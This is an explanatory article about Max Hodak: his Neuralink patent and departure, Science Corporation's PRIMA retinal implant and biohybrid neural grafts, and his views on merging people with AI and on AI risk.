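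Neuralink's researchers tested this in mice, using neurons from mouse embryos. Eleven mice learned to raise and lower a tone for a water reward by changing the activity of the added cells, and as a group they did better than chance by the third day of training. Sending signals into the brain was harder. Three of seven mice learned to respond to the signals, after 21 days on average. According to the patent, the others failed because too few cells took up the gene for light sensitivity.

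The application gave two reasons for wanting such an interface: to treat neurological disorders and to ease the bottleneck between biological and digital information. The second reason sounds like Musk's complaint about bandwidth. It is weak evidence of what Hodak believed, because he was one of a dozen inventors and applicants have a strong incentive to make an invention sound important.

The patent shows that by 2021 Hodak was involved in work on a replacement for the threads that Neuralink was still preparing for its first patient. He and his co-inventor Alan Mardinly founded Science Corporation that year, and it is developing its own living-neuron interface. Neuralink has not said whether it is still pursuing the idea in the patent.

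### The departure

Hodak announced his exit on Twitter on 1 May 2021. "I am no longer at Neuralink (as of a few weeks ago)," he wrote, adding that he had learned a lot there and remained "a huge cheerleader for the company!" He gave no reason for leaving. When someone replied that they did not like to see leaders leave a company before it had a product on the market, and that it seemed too early, Hodak answered, "Same."

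Kahn and Vanian took Hodak's reply on Twitter to mean that leaving was not his choice. That is the most natural reading, though someone who had resigned reluctantly could also have written it. Duke Capital Partners, which has invested in Science Corporation, says he chose to leave because the tools for a new company were finally within reach. An investor has an interest in telling it that way, whereas Hodak wrote the reply himself, within weeks of his departure.

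The exact date of his departure is uncertain. "A few weeks" before 1 May suggests late March or April, and XPRIZE's *Max Hodak* says he started Science Corporation in April. He may therefore have already left when the video of Pager came out. Kahn dates his resignation to August 2021, which the tweet rules out.

Former employees said Hodak's relationship with Musk had become untenable as Neuralink fell further behind Musk's timelines. At the 2019 launch, Musk had hoped to have the device in a human patient by the end of 2020. When Hodak left, the company did not yet have the FDA's permission to implant it in a person.

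Accounts of the work make the strain easy to believe. Hanson, who left in 2018, described a mismatch between the fast pace of engineering and the slow pace of basic science. Animal studies took months or years, but engineers were under pressure to act in days or weeks, so they sometimes had to settle matters such as electrode design before the results came in. A technical employee from 2019 said Musk was dissatisfied even though the team was moving at "unprecedented speeds". Under a rule that staff attributed to Musk, whoever managed a supplier had to take responsibility for its delays and could not blame the supplier. Sankaran (2021), in *President of Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink tweets he has left company*, relayed similar complaints from a 2020 report by STAT, a medical news site, about projects that Neuralink rushed into and then cancelled just as quickly.

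Hodak caused some of the trouble himself. He put the heads of software in charge of building new offices in Fremont, California, a job that required specialist contractors and environmental permits. Former employees remembered him saying that this was meant "to shake things up". After many months of delays, the company gave the project to two managers with backgrounds in mechanical engineering. Other founders left too, and by January 2022 only Seo and Merolla remained of the eight who had started the company with Musk.

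Most of these witnesses spoke anonymously because they feared Musk's anger or had signed nondisclosure agreements. They could see missed deadlines firsthand, but they may not have known what Musk and Hodak discussed in private. Hodak declined to give Kahn and Vanian a statement, and Musk and Neuralink did not respond.

The reporting does not connect Hodak's departure with a disagreement about AI. The news stories of May 2021 gave no reason for it, and the former employees talked about deadlines, shifting priorities and management. Neither Hodak nor Musk has said publicly that they disagreed over whether people should merge with AI.

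### Hodak on Musk as a boss

Hodak has spoken well of Musk before and after leaving Neuralink. At the 2019 launch, he praised Musk's "incredible optimism" and said people had to be very careful about telling Musk that something was impossible. In his 2026 interview with Y Combinator, he called Neuralink "the ultimate startup PhD" because it had taught him how to run a company that combines many technical fields, according to Stellar Moments' *Max Hodak* (2026).

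Hodak gave TechCrunch an example of Musk's judgement. He would sometimes see two opposite solutions to a problem and ask Musk whether it should be A or B. Musk would say it was definitely B, "and the problem would never come back".

Hodak has reasons to be polite about Musk, since he works in a small field where Musk is powerful and many investors admire him. But the story is specific, and it fits what former employees said about who made the decisions. They remembered waiting for Musk's attention and then having to change direction after his visits, while Hodak, who had more access to him, remembers getting clear answers.

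## What Hodak has said about AI and brain interfaces since leaving (2021-2026)

Hodak has run his own company, Science Corporation in Alameda, California, since 2021, so its products are better evidence of his aims than anything Neuralink built while Musk made the decisions. Science Corporation has raised more than $900 million. Dina (2026), in *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m*, reported that the latest round valued it at $3.5 billion. Hodak has begun to talk about AI in interviews.

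### A chip for blind people

Science Corporation's first product, PRIMA, is for people who have lost the light-sensitive rods and cones in the retina, usually to age-related macular degeneration, but still have a working optic nerve. Daniel Palanker of Stanford University invented the device, and the French company Pixium Vision began the main trial. According to Medical Device Developments, Science Corporation announced in April 2024 that it had bought the technology. It also finished the trial.

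The patient wears glasses with a camera and a projector. The projector sends an infrared image onto a chip two millimetres across under the retina. Each pixel of the chip is a solar cell with an electrode, so the light delivers both the power and the picture. Where light lands, the chip stimulates the bipolar cells, which normally receive signals from the rods and cones.

The choice of layer matters because a healthy retina compresses the output of about 100 million bipolar cells into 1.5 million optic nerve cells, which carry features such as edges, motion and colour. An earlier company, Second Sight, stimulated the optic nerve cells, and its patients saw separate flashes that never formed a picture. PRIMA stimulates the bipolar cells, so the retina still does the compression. Hodak describes the result as normal sight, but in black and white with a small field of view.

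The trial had 38 patients in five countries, who gained an average of 25.5 letters on an eye chart. According to Science Corp., 84% reported that they could read letters, numbers and words, though a doctor told BrightFocus that they read "not fast, not quickly". The company launched PRIMA in Europe on 22 July 2026 with approval covering 30 countries, and it was available in Germany by November. The FDA has not authorised it in the United States, where the company is seeking approval through a route for rare conditions.

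### An implant that grows into the brain

Science Corporation's biohybrid interface is much less advanced and much closer to Musk's ambitions. In Science Corp.'s *Biohybrid neural interfaces*, Hodak and his team wrote in November 2024 that destroying 10,000 cells to record from 1,000 could be justified for somebody with a serious injury. It would not work for millions of neurons, so they follow the same idea as the Neuralink patent that names Hodak: living neurons on the surface of the brain grow fibres into it, and an added gene makes them fire in response to light. Science Corporation's version works like this:

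1. Biologists edit a line of stem cells to hide them from the immune system, then grow neurons from them. One line could serve every patient, whereas cells made from a patient's own tissue would take many months and cost over a million dollars.
2. They load the neurons into a device, where each one sits close to a microscopic lamp and a recording electrode. The cell bodies stay there after the operation.
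3. To send a signal, the device lights a lamp and the neuron beside it fires. To read one, the electrode detects the added neuron responding to the brain.

A million added neurons might form a billion connections. If they died, Hodak says, the patient would mostly be no worse off than before.

The published evidence comes from mice. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a cortical biohybrid implant guides goal directed behavior*, Brown, Zappitelli and colleagues, including Hodak, tested whether a mouse could use a signal sent into its brain through such a graft. They loaded about 90,000 neurons from mouse embryos into a scaffold five millimetres square and laid it on the brain. The mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port. It then had to choose the left or right port, depending on whether a light had just stimulated the graft, and received water if it chose correctly.

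Five of the nine mice learned the task within three weeks, taking 9.6 days on average. All four mice whose grafts lacked the light gene failed, as did all four whose scaffolds contained no neurons, so the successful mice were not simply noticing the lamp. For comparison, the researchers put a light gene into the brain's own neurons in seven other mice, and six of them learned.

So information did get from the graft to the brain, but very little. In their best sessions, the nine mice averaged 0.25 bits per second. The light stimulated the graft as a whole, and the mouse only had to notice whether the graft had been stimulated. Other researchers have found that mice can detect the firing of just a few hundred neurons, so the task is a poor measure of how well the graft connected. Brown and colleagues also could not explain why four mice failed, since the number of light-sensitive cells did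 not predict success.

In February 2025 Hodak expected the first person to receive such a graft around 2030. The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor* (2026) reported that the company could take a first step in 2027 by laying a pea-sized sensor with 520 electrodes on a patient's brain during surgery that is already scheduled. In November 2026 the company was still designing its first human trials with Murat Günel, a neurosurgeon at Yale.

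### What the interfaces are for

Hodak told Y Combinator in March 2026 that there is "something to" the idea of merging people with machines, but that brain interfaces are more immediately about health and longevity. He called AI and brain interfaces "really parallel but very distinct stories". Musk, by contrast, wants brain interfaces mainly to keep people from falling behind AI.

Hodak's case for longevity builds on the conclusion he drew from *The Matrix*, that engineers could in principle replace everything but the brain. Medicine has made progress against heart disease and cancer, but everybody still dies. He argues that replacing a failing body would make curing it unnecessary. He said in *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025) that he would be disappointed to be "murdered by my heart or my pancreas". His company is also developing Vessel, a machine that keeps organs supplied with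 oxygenated blood. He hopes to make it small enough for a patient to take home as a backpack.

PRIMA supports part of this argument, since it restored some sight without anyone working out why each patient's cells had died. But the brain also ages, and replacing the body around it would not stop dementia. Hodak hopes grafted neurons might one day help with degenerative disease, but he told Inner Cosmos that this is very hard and he did not want to overpromise. His suggestion that the first people to live to a thousand may be alive today goes far beyond anything his company has demonstrated.

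Hodak's longer-term goal is consciousness. He says that if the quest for AI ends in superintelligent machines, the quest for brain interfaces ends in conscious ones. He suspects that intelligence and consciousness are separate, and in Arena Magazine's *A Quest for Consciousness* he said it is unclear to what extent large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are conscious. Watching behaviour may never settle the question, because an observer can always explain what an animal or machine does without mentioning experience. Hodak thinks researchers may have to connect their own brains to find out. One test would be to use a theory of consciousness to design a sense that nobody has, such as direct perception of a surrounding field, and see whether a person then experiences it.

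That could be a good test of a theory about human brains. It is less clear that it would work for machines, because a person who connected to one and felt something new would know only that they themselves had had an experience, and the machine might still have none on its own.

Like Musk, Hodak has described people joining with AI through very fast connections. He told Y Combinator that once people understand how the brain produces consciousness, they could eventually build superintelligent, conscious machines "that we can be part of." Musk wants such a connection mainly for protection, while the benefits Hodak describes in interviews are a longer life and new kinds of experience.

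### Better thoughts at the same speed

Hodak doesn't expect an implant to raise a person's output by many orders of magnitude, which Musk told Urban it should do. "You're not going to make it so you can just convey thoughts more quickly," Hodak told Moonshots Podcast in 2025, citing the same limit of about 10 bits per second on attention that Zheng and Meister describe.

The rates he has given in several interviews show how little a healthy person would gain from today's implants. Dividing a message of 1,000 bits by each rate gives the time it takes to send:

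| Method | Bits per second | Time for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 40 | 25 seconds |
| Typing | 20 | 50 seconds |
| Implant that decodes attempted speech | 20 to 25 | 40 to 50 seconds |
| Implant that decodes intended movement | 5 to 10 | 100 to 200 seconds |
| Electrodes inside a blood vessel | 0.5 | about 33 minutes |

Hodak's figures are rough, and his figure for typing is double Zheng and Meister's estimate for a fast typist. By his numbers, someone who swapped a keyboard for a movement implant would take two to four times as long to send the same message. "I wouldn't get serious brain surgery for that," he told Y Combinator. Even the slowest of these rates is an improvement for a person who can neither speak nor type. His near-term target for such patients is an implant that matches speech.

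For everyone else, he hopes interfaces will carry new kinds of content. People can picture a scene but cannot send the picture to someone else, and an implant might be able to read it from the brain. This is close to Musk's bouquet example, and the same doubt applies.

Hodak's other idea is to add new areas to the brain. A person might still communicate at 40 bits per second but draw on more skill, knowledge or memory for each word. He described these areas to Arena Magazine as patches of cortex "pre-trained to have some reasoning capability", which would help people make better decisions instead of faster ones. This is a more plausible way around the bottleneck than Musk's. The visual system already turns a large amount of data into awareness of something simple, such as a friend's face, and an added area might do the same for a difficult problem. But the mouse graft only let the animals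 detect a light, and nobody has yet put a trained skill into a brain this way.

### Patients first, and perhaps for a long time

Hodak and Musk both expect patients to be the first users, but Musk's argument depends on healthy people following quickly. Hodak said in 2025 and again in 2026 that he did not expect healthy 30-year-olds to get brain implants soon.

Hodak expects use to spread through ageing instead. Most people's bodies fail eventually, and at some age the benefit of restoring a lost ability will outweigh the risk of surgery. That age should fall as the devices improve. The turning point would come when a patient who had suffered something terrible gained an ability that healthy people envied. The interviewer in *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* had lost a video game to Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, who thought his implant made him faster than an ordinary player.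 Hodak agreed that bypassing the muscles saves tens of milliseconds, but he did not take this as a reason for healthy people to have the operation.

Cost is another obstacle. Hodak told the Moonshots audience that American insurers might pay around $200,000 per patient for PRIMA, which needs only an hour of outpatient surgery. He has warned that health budgets grow slowly and that it would be a catastrophe if new technology led people to spend ten times as much on healthcare. He thinks ultrasound might one day help people focus or sleep without brain surgery, but it would not connect them to an AI.

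Hodak says he cannot see past 2035 because the world is changing so fast, and in early 2025 he expected the first biohybrid graft in a person only around 2030. If superintelligence arrives on a similar schedule, nearly everyone will face it without an implant, so implants would offer little defence. Hodak does not draw this conclusion himself, but it follows from his dates.

### What it would mean to merge

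When the same interviewer asked whether people would one day merge with AI, Hodak said they would, but that it depends on what merging means. He based his answer on the binding problem, the question of how the activity of billions of separate neurons becomes one experience. For example, when a bluebird flies past, different parts of the brain process its colour, movement and song, yet a person perceives a single bird.

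The two halves of the brain pose the same puzzle on a larger scale. Each hemisphere processes half of the visual field, but people experience a single scene. The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres, joins the hemispheres. Surgeons used to cut it in some people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures spreading. In later experiments, these patients sometimes behaved as if two agents shared one head.

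Hodak instead wants to join minds. He reasons that if a cable can bind two hemispheres into one mind, a similar cable could perhaps add a third, which might be a machine at the other end of a network. He estimates that the connection would need only tens of megabits per second, which is still at least 250,000 times the rate of speech. He too wants high bandwidth, but for joining minds rather than sending messages. He thinks minds could be joined this way within about a decade.

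His best natural example is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006 with joined skulls. A bridge of tissue links their thalami, the structures deep in the brain that relay signals from the senses. Each can see to some extent through the other's eyes, and they can coordinate without speaking, yet they don't mistake each other's thoughts for their own. Hodak does not know whether the bridge merges part of their experience or just carries messages between two separate minds, and he would like researchers to study it in more depth.

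The twins' brains grew together from before birth, so they are weak evidence about joining two adults. Hodak points out that people born with severe cataracts who had them removed as adults could not make sense of what they saw, because their brains had missed an early period of development. He also says adult brains adapt more than people realise. A person who gets feedback from an electrode can learn to control a neuron within minutes, but this falls far short of sharing a mind.

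Hodak talks about joining people with each other as well as with AI, partly because connecting people may be easier. Building a conscious machine would take a breakthrough in physics and neuroscience, whereas another person's brain is already conscious. Connecting brains also fits his interest in longevity. He imagines a long-married couple who connect their brains for the last year of one spouse's life. Memories and habits of thought would spread across both brains, so the death of one brain might be like a stroke from which the joint mind recovers.

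The drawback would be a change in personality, since the couple would partly average into each other. Hodak prefers that to uploading, in which a machine scans and destroys the brain and then runs a copy. The copy would believe it was him, but that would not comfort him much if he were dying of cancer. He admits that his friends are evenly split on the question.

Urban was troubled that Musk's argument didn't explain how a connected AI would stop being something separate from the person. Hodak's answer is that the AI becomes part of the person when the two share one experience. Nobody knows what it takes to reach that point, and reaching it would not settle whose goals the joint mind would have. If two spouses joined minds, their goals might average out, but a person's goals might count for very little in a mind shared with a superintelligence.

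### How worried Hodak is about AI

Hodak told the Moonshots audience that artificial general intelligence, which could do almost any intellectual work that people can, and superintelligence are both "definitely happening". He has little patience for people who dismiss language models as glorified autocomplete, because researchers keep finding patterns inside them that resemble those in the brain. If the resemblance holds, translating between a brain and an AI should be easier.

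When asked in 2026 what he was most excited about, Hodak volunteered his "p(doom)", a common term for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. He said it was not zero but well below 50%, and that he was generally optimistic. That range is wide enough to include a 10% chance, which most people would consider alarming.

Hodak's optimism may rest partly on a view he gave in 2025. He thought the design behind language models was a good explanation of the cortex, but that it needed something more to have real agency, meaning goals and initiative of its own. People had put models into loops that kept them working, but a human still supplied the prompt, so it "might be that the agency remains with the humans", he said. The remark was tentative and concerned the AI systems of early 2025. An AI can also do harm while carrying out an assignment that a human gave it.

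He added that people who took part would have a "huge advantage", and that societies needed to think about this. It is unclear whether he meant people with brain interfaces or anyone who uses AI well. If he meant brain interfaces, the remark adds to doubts about Musk's hope that implants would spread power.

Someone at the same event said "I don't know" when the discussion turned to whether merging with AI is the only way through. The transcript does not label the speakers, and the remark runs straight into the host's words, so it is not good evidence of Hodak's view.

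Hodak does not discuss how to align AI with human goals or how governments should regulate it in any of these interviews. His complaint to Scientific American about regulation was about the years it takes to get new treatments to patients. Core Memory notes that he has given relatively few interviews, so he may well have opinions on AI policy that he has not shared.
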